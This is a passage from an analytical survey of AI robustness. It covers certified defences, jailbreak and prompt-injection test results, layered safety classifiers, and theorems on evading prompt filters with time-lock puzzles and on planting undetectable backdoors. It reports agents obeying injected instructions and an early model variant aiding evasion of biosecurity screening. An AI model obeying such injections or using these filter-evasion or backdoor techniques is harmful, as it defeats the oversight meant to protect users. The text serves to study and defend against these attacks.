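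Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that certified training has made little progress at 8 steps since the first interval methods, and that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test pictures. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate pictures instead, the results were always worse. Each individual proof remains valid, but published certified accuracies probably somewhat overstate the share of new pictures for which one should expect a proof.

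### Poisoned data and text

Voting can also protect against data poisoning. The developer splits the training data into, say, 250 parts, trains a separate model on each, and has the models vote. Each record's content alone determines which part it goes into, so adding a bad record does not move the others. One added record can then corrupt only one model, which changes the gap between the top two answers by at most two votes. If the winning answer leads by 61 votes, 30 added records cannot overturn it, whatever they contain.

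The drawback is that each model learns from only a small part of the data, which for CIFAR-10 would be 200 pictures. Thirty records is also few if the attacker can buy an expired web domain that supplies thousands. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to the training labels instead of the input. Its certificate covers an attacker who changes labels, but not one who also adds a trigger to the pictures.

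For text, researchers usually limit how many words or tokens the attacker may change. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that makes many copies of the user's text, removes random parts of each, and combines the language model's results. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each copy keeps 10 of them. If an attacker changes 5 tokens, about 58% of the copies contain none of the changed tokens, so the attack can affect only the other 42%. If at least 92% of copies led to a refusal before the attack, more than half still will. If the attacker changes 20 tokens, fewer than 10% of the copies are unaffected, and this argument no longer guarantees a refusal.

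In tests on the open model Llama-3, Cheng and colleagues cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. That is a good result, but it was measured against particular attacks. The proof covers only a limited number of changed positions, and a person who writes a jailbreak from scratch can change every position.

Verifying a small filter in front of a chatbot is easier. The 2026 competition included two such filters, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one for medical queries. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units classifies the list. The verifier then checks a box of values containing all the rewordings the benchmark's designers generated. The guarantee doesn't cover rewordings that land outside the box, and nobody verifies the much larger model that produces the numbers. *Certified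 Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to inputs that combine images and text, for decisions such as whether to flag an input as unsafe.

### What a certificate is worth

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, the certificate guarantees only that nearby inputs will get the same wrong answer.

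Certificates are useful for new inputs as well as test sets, because a developer can calculate one for each input that arrives. If a picture has a certified radius R, the model gives the same answer to every picture within distance R of it. So if an attacker made the picture by changing a correctly classified original by no more than R, the model's answer is still correct.

Real attackers don't have to stay within such a limit. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but if it changes even 1,000 colour values by 25 steps each, the distance is 3.1, more than any in the table. Attackers can also rotate the picture, put a sticker on the object or use a different picture. Researchers can certify robustness to some of these changes, one kind at a time, but so far only when the changes are tiny. For example, a benchmark for indoor robots in the 2026 competition covers camera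 movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre.

The best reply is that some tasks have few inputs, whose possible values are limited by physics. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, is the standard example. Its 45 small networks take five measurements, such as distance and speed, and recommend a turn. Because each measurement has a known range, a verifier can check a safety rule across whole regions of possible situations instead of around individual examples. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

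Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, contributed a benchmark with networks that estimate how much longer a component will last, because aviation authorities want evidence that such software has no unintended behaviour. Another benchmark tests whether a network's plan for a power grid keeps voltages and line loads within tolerance. These are test problems, and Collins describes its own as a use case for future avionics, so they are better evidence that people want proofs than that verified networks are in service.

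Even in these cases, the proof does not show that the measurements are accurate. If an attacker fakes a second aircraft's position signal, a fully verified network will recommend the correct turn to avoid that nonexistent aircraft.

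## How well do today's language models and agents withstand attack?

Nobody can verify a language model as large as those in everyday use, so the evidence about its security comes from trying to break it. The results can look contradictory. Davies (2025) remarks in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and perhaps very hard in some companies' papers. Both impressions are partly true, because safeguards differ enormously between models and topics.

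### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The clearest evidence on published defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, each with a method they thought likely to beat it. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, while the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

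The team used four families of attack. Gradient attacks work much as they do on images. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that work. In search, a language model keeps rewriting the most successful attempts so far. The fourth family was attacks written by people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. In all four, the attacker tries something, sees how close it came and revises it.

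| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds, repeats or marks text so that the model sticks to its task or refuses harmful requests | 95% or more for all three |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks and the right response to them | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
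| Secret checks (2) | Tests whether outside text has hijacked the model, using a prompt the attacker does not know | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

Keeping a defence secret can add little protection. One of the secret checks runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the model takes the same action both times, the action probably came from injected text, not the user. The search attack beat this defence 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know it existed, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

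Most of the researchers who overestimated their own defences had tested them on fixed collections of known attacks. Suppose a developer gathers 1,000 jailbreaks from the internet, trains a filter on 800 of them and finds that it blocks all of the other 200. This would be a good test in most of machine learning, where future inputs should resemble the ones held back, but an attacker will look for inputs that do not resemble them. Only 2% of the attacks in a standard test set succeeded against one model trained to resist prompt injection, but 96% succeeded once Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks to that model. Some test sets also consist of prompts that worked on older models, and these may fail on a newer model even without the defence.

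Other researchers had used generic automated attacks with little computation. Such attacks are much weaker on text than on pictures. The gradient predicts the effect of small changes, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Replacing a word is a larger change, so the gradient gives only a rough idea of which replacement would help. The best-known gradient attack on language models makes 256,000 queries to find 20 tokens, so the failure of a shortened version is very weak evidence that a model is secure.

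The three training-based defences also didn't use fresh attacks at every training step, which is what made adversarial training work for image classifiers. Their developers trained the models on weak attacks or ones prepared in advance.

People were still the best attackers. On the scenarios where the team compared them, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants together succeeded 100% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred participants broke it, but that is the right way to count for a company with millions of users.

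Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. They also tested the defences one at a time and gave the search program the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker would seldom see. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the original papers' claims, but provide little evidence about how long a commercial system with several defences would withstand attack.

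### Measuring jailbreaks in hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, often in partnership with the companies that make them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. With these jailbreaks, the models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

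The effort needed to jailbreak leading systems rose greatly. AISI tested two such systems, released six months apart, for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Finding one took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

That figure comes from comparing only two systems. An attack that was already public worked on the first, while the second required a new one, so part of the gap reflects the extra time it takes to invent an attack rather than look one up. Expert hours also measure only the effort needed for the first success. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, other users can apply it in minutes until the developer blocks it. On the other hand, AISI's team became more skilled over the period, so a comparison with equally skilled attackers might have shown a larger improvement.

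Biological misuse is one of the best-defended topics. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Jailbreaking the latest models from different companies for similar requests took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models with public weights did much worse because an attacker can remove the refusals and switch off any filters around the model.

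A model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack in a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. When AISI compared each model's resistance with its score on a hard science exam, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Many people had hoped that jailbreaks would fade as models became clever enough to see through them, but both AISI and Davies attribute the gains in robustness mainly to what companies spend on safeguards. A more capable model can be easier to attack if a weaker model monitors it and cannot follow everything it understands.

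A company can choose to spend more on defending its models, which is fairly good news for policy. It also means that a weakly defended model is partly the result of a decision. In July 2026, FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that two of four leading models held out under identical testing, while the other two each broke for under $300.

AISI's newer results show that safeguards can still be broken. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts tested an OpenAI model's safeguards against misuse for hacking and found a universal jailbreak. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), probably describing the same test, reports that this took about six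 hours. The earlier biological test took seven, but the topics and the attackers' tools differed, so the similar times don't show that progress has stopped.

### Safeguards in layers

A developer can stop a harmful exchange at several points. Refusal training changes the model so that it tends to decline harmful requests. An input classifier screens the user's message before the model answers, and an output classifier screens the answer and can cut it off. Some classifiers use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, instead of its text. The developer can also run slower checks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, then ban accounts or fix weaknesses. OpenAI describes its safeguards as a combination of trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of threats.

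Three layers that each missed 10% of attacks would together let through only one in a thousand if their mistakes were unrelated, but real layers are less independent. An attacker can keep revising a prompt until it passes all of them, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones. Still, every layer narrows the range of prompts that work, and an attacker who cannot tell which layer blocked an attempt learns less from it.

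Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues there described the first version in January 2025. They wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used a language model to generate many sample conversations of each kind, and trained an input classifier and an output classifier on them. When a new threat appears, the developer can amend the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

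A group of 183 outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to make an early prototype answer ten forbidden questions. None found a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation to run, so the team built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the new version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

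An extra 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 more refusals per million requests. Nearly all of them would affect people with harmless questions, because very few users want to make a chemical weapon. The classifiers' narrow focus keeps this number low. A filter for all harmful content would have to judge far more borderline requests, since people have many legitimate reasons to ask about medicines or network security.

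In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system with eight levels. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The often-quoted figure of 3,000 hours comes from a prototype that was too strict to sell, so it doesn't apply to more practical systems like this one.

A successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026. Its classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A lightweight first check, partly based on the model's activations, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second check that uses more computation. Anthropic reported that this cut computation 40-fold compared with running the second check on everything, with a refusal rate of 0.05% in ordinary use. In more than 1,700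 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

The following month AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its targets included Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. Earlier automated attacks had mostly needed confidence scores or a set of human-written jailbreaks, but this one needs only a signal of whether the system blocked each attempt.

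The attack's weakness is that it needs a great many attempts, and the classifiers flag large numbers of them. A developer who checks only single conversations will miss the attempt that succeeds, but watching accounts over time can reveal the search and let the developer shut it down, at least until the attacker spreads it over many accounts. The slow checks may therefore matter more than their position at the end of the chain suggests.

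### The models of autumn 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained more heavily for robustness than its predecessors. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, which used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, shows that the company has learned some of the lessons of the failed defences. Attacker models wrote the prompts for its fixed jailbreak tests, and half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. In a second kind of test, attackers adapted over several turns of conversation, and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt within the attacker's budget. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the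 public product.

The comparison with Sol somewhat overstates Astra's advantage. The fixed prompts came from attackers instructed to jailbreak earlier models, so earlier models were bound to do badly on them. Astra's improvement against unfamiliar, adaptive attackers is better evidence of its robustness.

It did not carry over fully to the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's statement that it had seen regressions in jailbreak resistance and had adjusted how readily the model refuses high-risk requests. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had found one such problem before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening, unlike earlier OpenAI models. SecureBio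 told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so one layer of defense made up for the failure of another. The case also shows that a new model may be less robust than the old one. SecureBio received access on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings four days later, less than three weeks before the public release. Without that test, the classifiers might have been the only effective safeguard on this kind of request.

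Companies and outsiders do not always agree about what counts as a successful attack. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic may well be right, but it was assessing its own model. A forbidden answer is easy to recognise, but it takes an expert to judge whether it would help anyone do harm, and publishing the evidence could itself be dangerous.

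### Why agents can be hijacked

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just read, such as a web page, into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts what comes next, which may be a command to use a tool, for example to send an email. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again.

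Developers put markers around the different parts of the sequence and train the model to give the user's words priority over a web page's. But the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence, and the training makes the model likely to follow this priority but doesn't guarantee it. If a sentence on the page looks enough like something the user or developer would want done, the model may produce the command that carries it out, and the software cannot determine where the idea came from.

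Telling the model to ignore every instruction in outside content would not solve prompt injection, because someone who asks an agent to deal with the requests in their inbox wants it to follow some of the instructions in those emails. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections were not obviously malicious and read like routine office procedure. A filter without access to the user's request cannot block such text without also blocking many ordinary messages.

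How often prompt injection works depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

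If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 86% of the time. The actual figure was lower even after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others, which an average success rate doesn't show. An attacker who can choose the task will choose one that is easy to attack, but a company can avoid assigning such tasks to its agents if it knows which ones they are.

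### Competitions and real attacks

The competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan in 2025 remains one of the largest tests of agents. Andy Zou and colleagues reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts, only about 3%, made an agent break its rules, but most agents did so in most scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

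A later competition, reported in March 2026, focused on attacks that hide instructions in outside content. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. The second condition matters because people who use agents often read only the final message, and would have no reason to check what else the agent had done. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

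Developers now use attacks from such competitions as a benchmark. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. But on Anthropic's own safety tests for coding and computer use, the same model scored between two older models.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show that the measured improvement in resisting attacks depends heavily on the test. The company's internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's prompt injections, up from 96.23% for an earlier model, so failures fell about 18-fold. Gray Swan tested the same two models on 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about threefold.

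The two tests count failures differently. As a rough conversion, if the internal failure rates applied independently to each of 15 attempts, the chance of at least one successful attack would fall from about 44% to 3%, which is still a much larger improvement than Gray Swan found. The most likely explanation is that Astra learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than attacks in general. Even the 8.5% may be too low, because the attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, and nobody had adapted them to Astra.

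OpenAI also tested agents by exposing them to a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions 52% of the time. Astra never did, although it interacted with the board in 27% of trials. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's 52% should not be used to estimate how often it would follow such instructions in everyday use.

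Prompt injection is now a threat outside competitions. In February 2026 an attacker published a tampered version of Cline, a popular coding assistant, that installed a second AI agent on the user's computer. People downloaded the tampered version about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. Days earlier the security researcher Adnan Khan had described how text in a public bug report could hijack the AI model that sorted Cline's reports and expose the credentials for publishing new versions. The second agent was a legitimate program, and the damage seems to have been slight, but the attacker could have used the same credentials to distribute malware.

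Microsoft described a more everyday use in the same month. Its researchers found that 31 companies had put more than 50 prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. The prompts instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. These were ordinary businesses looking for customers, and many may not have thought of this as an attack.

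### Better, and still breakable

The table puts the main improvements next to the failures that remained.

| Test | Earlier system | Later system | What still got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse (AISI) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | A universal jailbreak in both systems |
| Jailbreaks for hacking that the model refused (OpenAI) | 59% | 91.5% | About 1 request in 12 |
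| Injections resisted, OpenAI's own attacker | 96.23% | 99.79% | About 1 in 480 |
| At least one successful injection in 15 attempts (Gray Swan's attacks) | 27.0% | 8.5% | About 1 case in 12 |

Progress of this size matters in practice. A casual user who copies a jailbreak from the internet will now often fail against the best-defended models, and an attacker who needs seven hours of expert work may give up or get caught. AISI argues that even temporary delays are valuable because they give governments and companies time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available.

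For agents, the remaining failures matter even at low rates, because attackers can easily copy hidden text. If each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who sends 1,000 poisoned emails has about an 88% chance of at least one success. OpenAI now sells always-on agents, built on Astra, that read outside content without anyone watching each step.

Davies thinks developers are "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers, who have found more sophisticated methods each time defences improved. In a December 2025 post about the agent in its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams aimed at people. In the same month David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that it may never be fixed the way SQL injection was, and advised designers to limit what a hijacked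 model can do. OpenAI has a commercial reason to lower expectations of its products, but the NCSC does not. The NCSC's argument is based on how language models process text. Neither organisation proves that a complete fix is impossible.

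## Does mathematics rule out a fully secure system?

No theorem can rule out perfect security for every possible system, because a chatbot that refuses every request withstands every jailbreak, even though it is useless. Valid impossibility results therefore depend on conditions, usually that the system stays useful or that the defence takes a particular form. News reports tend to omit these conditions. For example, the Help Net Security headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) is too broad, because no prompt can break a guardrail that blocks everything.

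### When accuracy and robustness conflict

In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has a label, +1 or −1. Its first value equals the label 95% of the time and is the opposite otherwise. Suppose it also has 10,000 weak values, each of which is 0.03 times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A single weak value predicts the label barely better than chance, but the noise mostly cancels out in an average, so a classifier that averages all 10,000 is right about 99.9% of the time.

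The attacker may change every value by up to 0.06. This is far too little to reverse the first value, but it is enough to turn each 0.03 into −0.03, so the weak values look exactly as they would for the opposite label.

Suppose an input's first value is +1 but its weak values point to −1. If nobody has attacked the input, its label is −1, and it is one of the 5% of cases with a misleading first value. If an attacker has altered it, its label is probably +1. The classifier receives the same input either way, so it must give the same answer. It can get above 95% accuracy on ordinary inputs only if it relies on the weak values, but it can withstand the attack only if it relies on the first value.

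In general, suppose the first value is right with probability p, which is at least one half. A classifier with an error rate of e on ordinary inputs then has a robust accuracy of at most

e × p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack can get at most 19% right under attack, and one that is 99.9% accurate can get at most 1.9% right. A classifier that uses only the first value gets 95% right with or without an attack.

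The theorem proves that some tasks force this choice, but classifying photographs may not be one of them. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured how far apart pictures from different categories lie in CIFAR-10 and several other common image datasets. The gaps were much larger than the changes researchers usually allow an attacker to make, so a classifier could in principle be both robust and accurate on those pictures. Bunzel's defended models may therefore have lost accuracy because of current training methods or a shortage of data.

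### Errors that are close to everything

A second group of theorems uses a strange property of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose inputs have 3,072 values, each drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Two random inputs are then about 78 apart. If a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. No arrangement of the errors avoids this. The general rule is

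share of inputs within distance r of an error ≥ Φ(r + Φ⁻¹(error rate)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in randomized smoothing. The worst case for the attacker is also the same as there, with all the errors behind one flat boundary. Improving the classifier helps very slowly. To push the distance for half the inputs from 2.33 up to 5, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about one in 3.5 million.

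In 2018, Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved results of this kind for inputs spread over a sphere or a cube, and Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues proved them for pictures that a smooth generator makes from random numbers.

However, the same rule applies to the true categories. If half the inputs in such a cloud were cats and half were dogs, nearly every cat would be within 2.33 of a real dog. But nobody can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog by an imperceptible change, so real pictures can't form a single cloud of this kind. Cats might form one cloud and dogs another, far away, and then a classifier that got 1% of cats wrong would have an error close to almost every cat. Whether real categories form such clouds is an empirical question. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues gets weaker as the pictures in a category become concentrated in a smaller part of the space of possible pictures,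 and nobody knows how concentrated real categories are.

### Stable networks that training does not find

For some tasks, a robust network exists but training fails to find it. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* that for some classification problems, once there is enough data, every network of a given fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable on some of the examples. Yet a larger or differently shaped network is accurate and stable on all of them. The accurate but unstable networks rely on a feature that matches the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Adversarial training does not help, because the theorem covers every network of that size, however developers train it.

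"Enough data" is a demanding condition. To guarantee q unstable examples, the theorem needs at least

C × q^1.5 × [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)…]^1.5

examples, where N₁, N₂ and so on are the numbers of units in the hidden layers, and C is a constant whose value the theorem leaves open. If C is 1, a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units needs about a million examples for one guaranteed unstable example, and about a billion for 100. A network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units needs about 10^45, which is more than anyone will ever collect.

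Even the stable network is guaranteed to withstand only tiny changes. With a million examples, C = 1 and a 99% chance that the theorem's conclusions hold, the guarantee covers changes of up to 10^−32 in each value, while a single step of colour is about 0.004. Real networks are unstable under much larger changes and on far more inputs, so this theorem probably doesn't explain their instability. Bastounis and colleagues conclude, more modestly than their abstract might suggest, that stability is still possible but developers will have to change their methods, for example by letting a network's dimensions vary with the data.

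### Hiding a request from a filter

A filter for a language model usually has to use much less computation than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use this difference to construct a model that no fast prompt filter can protect.

Their main tool is a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two large secret primes to get n, picks a random number r, and asks for the result of squaring r t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The creator can use the primes to compute the answer quickly.

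To see the shortcut in a small example, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n = 77, and t = 20. The solver has to raise r to the power 2^20, or 1,048,576. For any r that shares no factor with 77, powers repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 1,048,576 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60. The creator therefore needs only r^16, which takes four squarings instead of 20. With primes of realistic size and a t of one billion, the creator needs a few thousand multiplications and the solver needs a billion.

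The construction then works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt with an ordinary language model. Such a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and the attacker supplies the disguised bits in place of the random numbers. For instance, if a token has a probability of one quarter, the bits 00 could select it.
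3. The target model, which the proof builds for this purpose, works backwards from the prompt to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The prompt is sampled like ordinary innocent text, except that the random choices encode a message. A filter that could tell it from innocent text without doing about t squarings would have broken the puzzle. So if a filter does less work than that and accepts 99% of innocent prompts, it must also accept about 99% of prompts like this one.

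Ball and colleagues prove that a model can exist that extracts encrypted orders from small talk and obeys them, which means that no general method can produce a fast and reliable prompt filter for every model. They also state that filtering without access to a model's internals is impossible in principle, but this does not follow for any particular model. No developer would deliberately train a chatbot to behave this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour is contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before. In 2016 someone stole more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

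A milder version of the problem already arises when a weaker model filters the input to a stronger one. An attacker can then get past the filter without cryptography by writing in a form that only the stronger model can interpret.

The theorem does not cover a filter that uses the model's internal activations, as one of Anthropic's does, or one that uses as much computation as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would also need to be aligned. That is a fair worry, but a filter only has to accept or reject, so it has far fewer ways to do harm.

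Filtering the model's output is another way around the problem. After decrypting a request, the model still has to answer, and a filter can read the answer unless the model encrypts it too. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem for output filters, but in it they define harm using another puzzle, which takes too long for any feasible filter to solve. They accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is about harm that nobody can see in the text, and their example is a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain kinds of client.

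### Backdoors that testing cannot reveal

Before her work on the filter theorem, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 how a dishonest supplier could use cryptography to plant a backdoor that the customer cannot detect. One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier adds a component that checks tiny details of the input for a signed message. If the message is there, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original model.

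A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so no feasible amount of testing can reveal the backdoor. Even someone who has seen the supplier use the backdoor cannot make a new input that triggers it. However, a customer who inspects the weights might notice the extra component.

A second construction defeats inspection as well, but only for simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers that training does not change. The supplier draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. A customer who could detect the pattern from all the weights and training data could also solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

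These results limit what a customer can learn by testing a model or, in the second case, by reading it, but they do not show that a backdoor must survive. A customer can still use randomized smoothing to certify individual answers, even when the classifier comes from a dishonest supplier. In 2024, Goldwasser and other colleagues also described settings in which a customer can remove a backdoor without detecting it.

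An attacker does not need cryptography to hide a trigger from a customer who relies on a fixed test set. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) found in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* that someone who can edit a model can often add a trigger by altering a single unit, without changing any result on the owner's secret tests.

### Could new algorithms undo these results?

The theorems on filters and backdoors assume that certain problems are too hard to solve, and AI has recently been solving hard problems. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both posted proofs that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables, but it grows more slowly. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler refutation that followed a month later.

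This does not break the cryptography. A problem's solving time can grow more slowly than exponentially and still become far too long for any computer. Researchers have known for decades that the time needed to factor large numbers by the best published methods grows this way, and designers allow for it by using longer numbers. Cryptography also needs problems that are hard in randomly chosen cases, while the hypothesis was about the hardest cases of a different problem, so even if true it would not have shown that factoring is hard.

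The gain in speed may also be slight in practice. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, applies the new method to some lattice problems. It derives a running time with an exponent proportional to N/√(log N) for a problem of size N. When N is a million, the square root is only about 4.5, and the unknown constant in front could easily outweigh it. The paper describes itself as a derivation for mathematicians to review and does not claim a practical attack.

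Other results from 2026 bear more directly on the assumptions. In late November Anthropic published an attack on lattice problems. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that it only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two encryption standards. These standards are meant to replace RSA, an older system based on factoring, when quantum computers become powerful enough to break it. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, relays a review group of cryptographers' finding that the attack would take more computation than attacks already known. In the same month a preprint gave a faster-than-exponential algorithm for discrete logarithms, the problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography rests. 菅野 discusses whether it breaks a common signature scheme in a Japanese article, *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*.

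None of these results is about repeated squaring, on which the main time-lock puzzle depends. A large quantum computer would break that puzzle. Today's quantum computers are too small, but larger ones may become a threat sooner than many scientists predicted, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*. Ball and colleagues therefore point to newer puzzles based on lattices, to which the lattice results are relevant.

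Published results may also lag behind what the AI companies know. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, cites reports by Axios and Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the US National Security Agency they were making much faster progress than expected on breaking encryption, and that all three then paused this research. It would be unwise to treat any of these assumptions as settled. As Quanta Magazine reported in 2022, nobody has ever proved that any function in use is truly one-way, meaning easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

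One of Ball and colleagues' results would hold despite any future breakthrough. If the attacker and a specially built model share a secret random key as long as the harmful request, the attacker can combine the key with the request to produce a perfectly random string. Without the key, even a defender with unlimited computing power could not distinguish the resulting prompt from an innocent one. However, each key works for only one request, and the model must already be built to work with the attacker.

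### A theorem about description length

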